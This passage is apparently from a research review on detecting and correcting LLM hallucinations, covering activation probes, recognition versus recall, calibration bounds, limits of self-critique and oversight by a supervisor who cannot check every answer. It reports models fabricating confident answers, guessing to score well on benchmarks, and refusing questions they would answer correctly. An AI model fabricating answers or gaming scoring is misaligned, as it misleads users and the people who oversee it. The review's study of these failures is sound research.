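Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. In one version, they paired 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors and 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like true facts. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only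 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Reading too little or too much into a probe

As with the image encoders, a probe's failure does not show that the model's activations contain nothing about whether an associated answer is true. That information may be in another layer, or in a pattern too complicated to learn from 2,000 examples. The best probe also partly succeeded. The 95% confidence interval around its score of 0.69 is 0.66 to 0.72, well above guessing.

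The refusal training is stronger evidence, because it adjusted every attention and feed-forward block and so could have drawn on information anywhere in the network. But it was a single pass through 2,000 examples. The two experiments establish that associated errors are much harder to detect than unassociated ones with the same method and the same amount of data. They do not show whether the model that outputs "Chicago" also has "Honolulu" somewhere in its weights.

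A successful probe can also mislead, because it may be detecting something other than truth. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked how much activations add to what the output alone shows. In one task, a model had to name the catalogue identifier of a software weakness or attack technique from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. Probes on the activations did well, but for Qwen2.5-7B, a detector given only the identifier the model had written reached an AUROC of 0.98, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data.

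They therefore built a detector from the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, and then added the activations. This raised the AUROC on the identifier task by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions (0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama), where the probe alone was weaker. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 once the comparison included the full text of its reply.

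Scores also depend on which errors a test contains. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best detectors for severe errors scored 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that many detectors are best at flagging answers in which the model already expresses uncertainty, which readers could notice for themselves. Signals in the wording were worst at catching confabulations, which are worded without any hint of doubt, and signals from inside the network were the best of those compared. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' table, in which activations predicted associated errors poorly, but still better than output probabilities did.

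### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

There is good evidence that models hold some facts they fail to state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. At intervals they asked each model for the cure, and whether a named substance was the cure. Since the facts were made up, only the weights could supply the answers.

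In every model, recognition developed before recall. For a time, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance while almost never producing the right one. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. So a model's failure to produce a fact does not show that the fact is missing from its weights.

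They found the same gap in GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores put to it and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would then side with that person alone in about 70% of cases and with the other alone in 2.4%. It would accept both scores in about 10% and reject both in the rest. (These figures multiply the two rates together, which assumes that the two verdicts are independent.)

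However, recognizing an answer takes much less information than recalling it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the complete answer is hidden in the weights. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, and a model's weights narrow them down to ten but give it no way to choose among those ten. If it picks one, it will be right 10% of the time. If it judges other people's guesses by accepting anything on the shortlist, it will always accept the right answer and will reject a random wrong one 99% of the time. But its own answers all come from the shortlist, so it will accept all of them, including the 90% that are wrong.

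Real models fit this description less neatly, but two of Davidson and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. After they retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old. They also asked GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 which song held a certain place in the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Like Chicago in the Obama example, the song from the neighbouring week has a real association with the question.

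More reasoning did not close the gap. GPT 5.4's overall accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, but it became more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### How errors in judging lead to errors in answering

Two experiments suggest that models use the same knowledge to produce facts and to judge them. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), a model caught more false sentences on the subjects where it gave more correct answers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models and found that those that hallucinate less tend to be better at locating false passages in a text.

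Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a relation of this kind for models fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as a judge, by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|. The test for this judge is an equal mixture of valid training text and errors drawn at random from E. If err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the rate at which the judge is wrong, then

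err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts some errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them at least as often as they come up among random errors. If the judge rejects some valid training text, the model's total probability for statements below the threshold must be within δ of their share of the training text. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.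 Adding the two cases gives the formula.

A birthday has only one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the date never appeared in training, the judge is close to guessing, and nearly any date the model gives will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such questions are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

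The formula does not guarantee that a model that judges well will also generate well, and for a time the models trained on invented facts did not. The test also uses random errors rather than the model's own, so a good score does not mean that the judge would catch the model's mistakes. The theory fits unassociated errors, such as Portland for Brenda Johnston, better than associated ones, such as Chicago for Obama. Plenty of text favoured Chicago, but perhaps nothing in the model's training favoured Portland.

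A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because such a model is badly miscalibrated, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess anyway partly because of how people grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and awarding one point for a right answer and subtracting three for a wrong one. In general, the penalty is t/(1 − t) for a confidence threshold t, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

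This gives a model a reason not to answer, but it can follow the rule only to the extent that its confidence matches how likely it is to be correct. For associated errors, the probability LLaMA assigned to its answer did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at all.

### Why a detector needs examples of errors

A detector might instead learn what is true from outside the model, by studying many true statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is usually not enough. The paper assumes a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector is not told which world is real. It is shown the real world's true statements one after another, and it can check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each example, it guesses whether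 the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

They prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied this identification problem decades ago, and it can be solved only for a limited class of lists.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model produces all of them. In one possible world every number is true. In each of the others, only the numbers up to some limit are true. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because 1 might be the only true number. The adversary then shows 1 and 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, adds 3, and continues in the same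 way. Every number eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of the world where every number is true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports hallucination infinitely often.

(The example that Karbasi and colleagues give, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, does not work. The smallest number in each world identifies it, so a detector need only wait for that number to appear. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

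If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed. It checks whether the model can produce any of the falsehoods labelled so far, and if the model makes errors, one of them will eventually be on that list. The labels supply information about the world that the true examples lack. But the proof assumes that every falsehood is eventually labelled, so it doesn't show how few labels would be enough or how well a detector would handle unlabelled statements.

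### A supervisor who cannot afford the check

Somebody has to produce such labels, and checking can be expensive. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider a supervisor that sees only the model's text and has a limited budget. They present two theorems and illustrate them by asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and declines to answer in world B, where it does not.

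The first theorem concerns a model whose reply depends only on the question. A model counts as honest if it gives the appropriate reply with probability at least 1 − ε, for some ε below one half. In world A that reply is the conclusion, and in world B it is a refusal. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model gives each reply with the same probability in both. To be honest in both, it would have to give the conclusion and the refusal each with probability at least 1 − ε. Those probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than one, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

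The argument is correct and has the same structure as the burst-pipe case, with a study in place of a library. But it holds the model fixed while the world changes, and a model's weights depend on the world through its training text. If the study existed and other papers discussed it, a model trained in world A would have different weights from one trained in world B, and each might well answer honestly in its own world. The theorem therefore applies only to facts that did not affect training.

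In the second theorem, the model can consult documents, so its replies can differ between the two worlds. The question is whether it could learn to use them honestly. A supervisor rewards or penalises its answers but lacks the resources to find out whether the study exists, so a plausible invented conclusion earns the same reward in both worlds. Mason and Anand infer that training changes the model in the same way in both, so it cannot learn to answer in one and decline in the other.

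That inference is too strong. A supervisor who can check easier questions could teach the model a general habit, such as answering only when a retrieved document supports the answer, and the model might apply it to questions that nobody checks. Mason and Anand verified their proofs by computer, but for this theorem the verified part shows only that the updates are equal, assuming they depend on nothing but what the supervisor observes. The step from equal updates to equal behaviour is informal. The argument supports only the narrower claim that rewards for answers the supervisor cannot check do not themselves favour the true ones.

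### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Mason and Anand also asked four small open models how confident they were in their answers. The models reported more confidence when they were making things up, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. These scores are still informative, because treating high confidence as a warning would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72. But finding out that the ranking needs reversing requires questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite relation in their models, so a user could not assume either direction for a new one. Mason and Anand say little about how they collected these ratings.

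They prefer a signal from the computation itself, the entropy of the model's token probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy, −Σ p log p, is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Entropy reached an AUC of 0.757, only modestly better than the reversed confidence ratings. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented people or future events, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

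They propose that companies should release such signals with the text. A program receiving an answer would also get the entropy and probability of each token, a summary of the attention patterns and pointers to any documents the model used. Releasing the entropy alone added about 2.4% to the cost of running the model. By the data-processing inequality, these signals can give the supervisor more information than the text alone, but none that the model lacked. The first theorem still applies, because a model that cannot tell world A from world B computes the same entropy in both.

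In a test of the benefit, each of the four models answered 200 questions, and different signals were used to choose which answers to check. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Checking the 10% that were most suspect judging by length raised this to 79.2%, and choosing the 10% by entropy raised it to 81.7%. A random 10% would have given about 78.2%, and a perfect choice 85.8%, if every error found counts as corrected. So entropy is useful for choosing which answers to check when only a few can be checked, but it still misses many errors.

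Entropy is likely to miss associated errors in particular. Half of Mason and Anand's questions had no answer for the model to recall, so the fabrications they produced resemble Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors. On associated errors, answer probability, a closely related signal, scored 0.49. Mason and Anand found a similar weakness with invented references, which the models wrote with lower entropy than real ones, apparently because the format of a citation is easy to imitate. For those questions, they replaced entropy with a search for the cited source. When 30% of answers could be checked, the combined method reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for entropy alone.

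## A language model criticising its own answer

The simplest way to check an answer is to ask the model that wrote it to review it and answer again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information, such as a test result or a document. The review can improve the answer only if the model uses or works out something it missed the first time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-criticism on the leading models of the time. Each model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure both with and without using the correct answers in this way.

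| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once the answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

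With the answer key, a model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so even guessing can raise its score substantially. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have corrected half of its errors and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The wording of the request probably caused some of this. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 43.5% on the mathematics problems when it was asked to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

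Reviewing also uses several calls to the model that could generate new answers instead. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers over two rounds. This took nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

### Repairs and damage in newer models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted repairs and damage separately. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

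(1 − a)r − ah,

which is positive only if a is below r/(r + h). On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 right ones (5.4%). These rates put the break-even point at 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so revision lowered its score, although it was six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

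Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that r and h stay the same from one round of revision to the next. They derive that accuracy then converges to the same fraction, r/(r + h), wherever it starts, so a model that never spoiled a right answer would eventually reach 100%. Over five rounds, the accuracy of the older models they tested closely followed the predicted curves.

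In Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some models improved a lot. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. However, this model usually scores above 80% on GSM8K, so revision may mostly have fixed first attempts that were cut short or badly formatted.

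*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the models, revision improved the score on every test, most of all on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. On harder material, some of the improvement looks like the effect of simply answering a second time. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, Haiku's second answer was right 23% of the time when its first was right and 12% of the time when its first was wrong, so the first answer had only a modest influence on the second. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on the same questions, even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over the same number of fresh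 answers, so it is unclear how much the reviewing itself contributed.

A model could try to revise only the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested a similar approach on two small Qwen3 models whose answers a user had challenged. Its detectors predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. Using them to decide when to push the model towards keeping its answer raised accuracy by at most 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points for the two models, while a perfect detector would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5.

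### A bound from shared blind spots

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, analyses a case in which self-critique would be worth little. A checker scores each of the model's answers and accepts it if the score is high enough. A hidden variable represents the kind of problem, such as problems whose wording the model tends to misread. The generator and the checker share a blind spot if, for some kinds of problem, the generator is often wrong and the checker usually accepts its wrong answers.

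The main assumption is that S and T are independent given G and Z. In other words, if we take identical outputs to problems of the same kind, the checker is as likely to accept the wrong ones as the right ones. This means that I(T;S|G,Z) is zero, so the proof of the data-processing inequality carries over, with Z in place of the source and G known throughout:

I(T;S|G) ≤ I(T;Z|G).

The verdict adds no more information about correctness than the kind of problem does.

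The same proof works for k rounds of critique, with the list S₁, …, Sₖ in place of S, as long as the verdicts are jointly independent of T given G and Z. The bound does not grow with k, but several verdicts can still carry more information than one, up to that bound, because combining them averages out the randomness in each. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats a stricter case, in which evidence enters only once and each round works from the previous round's output, so information about the evidence can never increase from one round to the next.

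Brilliant also gives conditions under which a checker does add evidence. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability at least δ and wrong answers with probability at most 1 − ε, where δ is greater than 1 − ε. Each acceptance then adds at least log₂(δ/(1 − ε)) bits, where one bit doubles the odds that the answer is right. A checker that accepts 99% of wrong answers adds at most 0.014 bits per acceptance, even if it accepts every right one. Anyone can measure both rates using questions with known answers.

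### Five approvals of the same answer

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 665 of the 700 right ones and 150 of the 300 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted answers (665/815) are right.

If five independent checkers with these rates all accept an answer, the probability that it is right rises to 98%, since all five accept 77% of right answers (0.95⁵) but only 3% of wrong ones (0.5⁵). If the five verdicts are copies of a single judgement, the probability stays at 82%.

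Five reviews by one model vary because each is sampled separately, but they can still share a blind spot. Suppose that all 700 right answers and 150 of the 300 wrong ones look right to the model, and that each review accepts 95% of the answers that look right and 5% of the rest. The overall acceptance rates are the same as before, but five acceptances raise the probability that an answer is right only to 82.4%. More reviews cannot raise it further, because the 700 right answers and the 150 wrong ones look alike to the model, and 700/850 is 82.4%. A user who assumed the reviews were independent would expect about one in 60 of the answers accepted by all five to be wrong, but more than one in six would be.

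One review in this example carries about 0.19 bits of information about correctness. Any number of reviews together carry at most 0.31 bits, which is the information Z carries about correctness. The extra reviews mainly help identify the 150 wrong answers that do not look right.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) points out that a checker forced to repeat the first decision adds no evidence. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself therefore makes its self-assessments less informative. In the paper's example, an agent's self-assessments often disagree with its decisions. The agent kept 101 conclusions that it rejected when assessing them, and 44 of these were ill-founded. Of the 39 that it kept and approved, one was ill-founded.

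### How much the bound rules out

Brilliant acknowledges that the bound is uninformative until someone specifies Z. If Z is T itself, the independence assumption holds automatically and the bound becomes I(T;S|G) ≤ H(T|G), which is true of every checker. To be useful, Z has to come from a source other than the failures it is meant to explain, such as the published list of 17 categories of model error that Brilliant suggests. Someone would then have to show that I(T;Z|G) is small, which the paper does not do for any real model.

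The assumption also excludes a checker that makes real use of the question. Whether "42" is correct depends on the question, and a checker that reads the question and works it out again can separate right answers from wrong ones within a category. Brilliant mentions proof checkers, test programs and independently trained models as exceptions, but a model that redoes its own arithmetic may be one too. With only 17 broad categories, it would be surprising if a capable model's verdicts were no better than chance in all of them. The theorem describes one way self-critique could fail, but does not establish how often this happens.

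Other bounds avoid the assumption. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality with the weights and prompt as the source. This is safe but often rules out nothing, since a mathematics problem usually determines its own answer. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that, for yes/no verdicts, the rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between what the checker sees in good cases and in bad ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in the two cases. In the example with the blind spot, d is 0.5, so the two rates must add up to at least 50%. They add up to 55%, and the extra 5 percentage points come from noise that repeated reviews could remove.

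### The same error in somebody else's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge. It inserted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, and kept everything else identical. For example, when the question was what 1 + 1 makes, the text "The answer is 3" appeared either as the user's words or as the model's.

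The blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the message).

Tsui tested 14 open models, none of which reasoned at length before answering. Four, from the Qwen3 family, can do so, but Tsui switched that mode off. The table gives the models' average accuracy, and its last column shows the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error in the reply.

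| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in reply, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, with errors written by GPT-4.1 (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors that a language model had made (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. "But" and "However" reduced it less. Few companies let outsiders write the start of a model's reply, so Tsui could test only two closed models. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the one-step errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

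Missing knowledge cannot explain this difference, because the question and the weights are the same in both conditions and the model computes the right answer in one. The information is therefore present in the other condition too, but the model doesn't use it. The blind spot also isn't a fixed inability to recognise the error, because the model recognises it with the same weights when the speaker changes. Brilliant cites the 64.5% as background but warns against putting it into the bound, since failing to correct an error is not the same as accepting it.

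Two features of the experiment limit what the argument can establish. When the error is in the reply, nobody asks the model to check it, and the model continues the text or, often, stops. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, whereas Huang and colleagues measured what happens after models are explicitly asked to review their answers. Tsui also acknowledges that the speaker and the position in the conversation change together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of getting a new turn.

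The other limit is that the tested model had not made most of these errors itself. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but some of these corrections may be luck, because another attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds without the model noticing any error. For the other 90% or so, the information needed may be absent, take too much computation to derive, or go unused in both conditions. This is a reason to expect only modest gains from review in a fresh session, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes.

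### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no "Wait", "However" or other sign of a change of mind, while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning text contains between 30 and 170 such signs. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples, nearly all about subjects other than mathematics, and this reduced the blind spot on the three tests by 76%. A small part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the tests, but its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose sharply, for instance from 1.9% to 36.3% in school mathematics.

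Training a model to correct artificial mistakes may help less with the mistakes it makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The models improved little on their own mistakes, and even when they caught one, they often repeated it.

Tsui also examined the activations of two small models. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction that represents who is speaking. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction, towards the state for a user's error, raised accuracy on the school mathematics errors from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about half of the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along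 this direction, so it must work some other way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. A direction in the activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but shifting the model's activations along it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

Every conversation in Tsui's tests contains an error, so the tests can't show whether a word that raises doubt, such as "Wait", would spoil the correct answers that also occur in normal use. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four open models to state their confidence at each step of a mathematics problem. At their first mistake, their average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Inserting doubt at that point helped them recover, but inserting it after a correct step lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8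 percentage points. "Wait" is therefore useful only if the model has some signal for when to write it.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation. The paper treats an error as a small disturbance in the activations and multiplies together the matrices that describe how each step passes a disturbance on to the next. The spectral radius ρ of the product, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether disturbances grow or fade if the product is applied repeatedly. According to the paper's theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then grow until they dominate its predictions. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to restore correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

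The theory has serious problems:

- The threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1. By this formula, any word at all should remove the blind spot wherever there is one. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in that range, and their calculation for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where their theorem predicts no blind spot.
- Their proof derives that the disturbance must be smaller than the threshold, while the theorem states that it must be larger.
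- They model the user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations, but Tsui inserted both as text.
- They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four language models, but the rates they list for the four average about 36%.

Their remaining claim is that ρ was above 1 in two ordinary models and below 1 in two reasoning models. Even if those measurements are right, the two groups also differ in their training, which Tsui's experiment had already linked to the blind spot.

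### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and their developers usually train them with rewards for reaching the right result. In Tsui's tests, most of them had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own reply than with errors in the user's message. But a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text still had a blind spot of 49% on the one-step questions.

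Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because the same weights run with or without reasoning. When the error was in its own reply, it averaged 4.5% without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the average without reasoning to 79.3%. The same weights produced all three results, so they must already have contained the knowledge needed.

A model that corrects itself while working leaves fewer errors for a later review to find. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly in Zhang's tests. A second pass corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although many of the model's attempts ran out of space before finishing. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors.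 The same pattern would appear if stronger models caught more of the errors they can recognise before answering, because most of the remaining errors would be ones that rechecking the same information doesn't reveal.

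## Puzzles and plans, where the prompt already contains the answer

The statement of a puzzle or planning problem determines which answers are right, just as the number 8051 determines its factors, 83 and 97. A checker that has the problem and a proposed answer therefore has all the information it needs, so if its verdict is wrong, it has failed to compute something. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the checker may instead be wrong because it lacks the fact, which nobody can work out from the question alone.

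Checking the factors of 8051 takes one multiplication. Finding them usually takes longer. Somebody who tries the prime numbers in order reaches 83 only on the 23rd division, though somebody who notices that 8051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), has the factors at once. For numbers a thousand digits long, a computer can still multiply two proposed factors almost instantly, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

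NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. This belief is the main theoretical reason to hope that a model could judge answers better than it produces them.

### Two secret messages

Suppose somebody intercepts an encrypted six-letter message that names a day of the week. The sender used a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. The key shifts each letter by its own random number of places. For any six-letter word, exactly one key turns it into the intercepted letters, and all keys are equally likely, so MONDAY, FRIDAY and SUNDAY are as probable as they were before the interception. The mutual information between the message and the intercepted letters is zero, and no amount of computing can recover the message.

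Anyone who steals the key can read the message immediately, although the key on its own is just as uninformative. In the chain rule for new inputs, I(P;R) is zero here, so I(P;E|R) accounts for all the information about P.

RSA, a form of public-key encryption, works differently. The recipient publishes two numbers, say 8051 and 5. To send the number 20, the sender raises it to the fifth power, which gives 3,200,000, divides by 8051 and transmits the remainder, 3753. An eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 20 can repeat this calculation and confirm it. Without a guess, the eavesdropper can proceed as follows:

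1. Factor 8051 into 83 × 97, subtract one from each factor and multiply, which gives 82 × 96 = 7872.
2. Find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 7872. It is 3149.
3. Raise 3753 to the power 3149 and divide by 8051. The remainder is 20.

(Real systems also mix random digits into the message, so nobody can test guesses this easily.) With keys hundreds of digits long, the first step becomes very hard. The ciphertext and the public key still determine the message completely, so by Shannon's measure the eavesdropper has all the information needed to recover it.

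### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that treats these observers differently according to what they can compute:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X is what the observer sees, and Y is what it has to predict. V is the set of prediction rules available to it. Each rule takes X, or no input at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. A rule that gives the true value probability p receives a penalty of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that rules in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), is how much X helps an observer limited to the rules in V.

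Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X, so the measure is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information.

Computing can raise usable information, as a small example shows. Let X be a whole number from 0 to 29, with all thirty equally likely, and let Y be whether X is a multiple of 3. The observer can read only the last digit. In decimal, three of the numbers end in each digit, and exactly one of those three is a multiple of 3, so the digit doesn't help predict Y. H_V(Y) and H_V(Y|X) are both 0.92 bits, and the usable information is zero. If the numbers are written in base 3, the last digit is 0 exactly when the number is a multiple of 3, so the same observer predicts Y perfectly and the usable information is 0.92 bits. The conversion is reversible, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits in both bases.

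Decryption also increases usable information for an observer that can read English but not break codes. Unlike mutual information, the measure depends on direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. If V contains only quick computations, two large primes carry a great deal of usable information about their product, but the product carries very little about them.

For a language model, V might be every rule that a network of its size can compute in one pass. Written working is then like the change of base, because it puts what the prompt contains into a form that the next pass can use. But the definition uses the best rule in V, and a trained network is only one rule, possibly a poor one, so a model may fail to use information that is usable for a network of its kind. The probes in the earlier cases estimate the information usable by small classifiers, not by a whole network.

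Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information and that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. lydianottingham objects, as with the random process whose mean is unknown, that the extra information comes from the function, since someone trying out keys must know the language to tell a message from gibberish and must also know how to decrypt. The point about language is right for many ciphers but not for this example, because anyone with the public key can confirm a candidate message by encrypting it again. Knowing how to decrypt adds no bits about the message, because a method of factoring is the same whatever the message was.

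A simpler defence is that the theorem is about mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged, so the inequality holds with the two sides equal. Usable information instead measures what a particular kind of observer can get from a source.

### An irrelevant answer that helps

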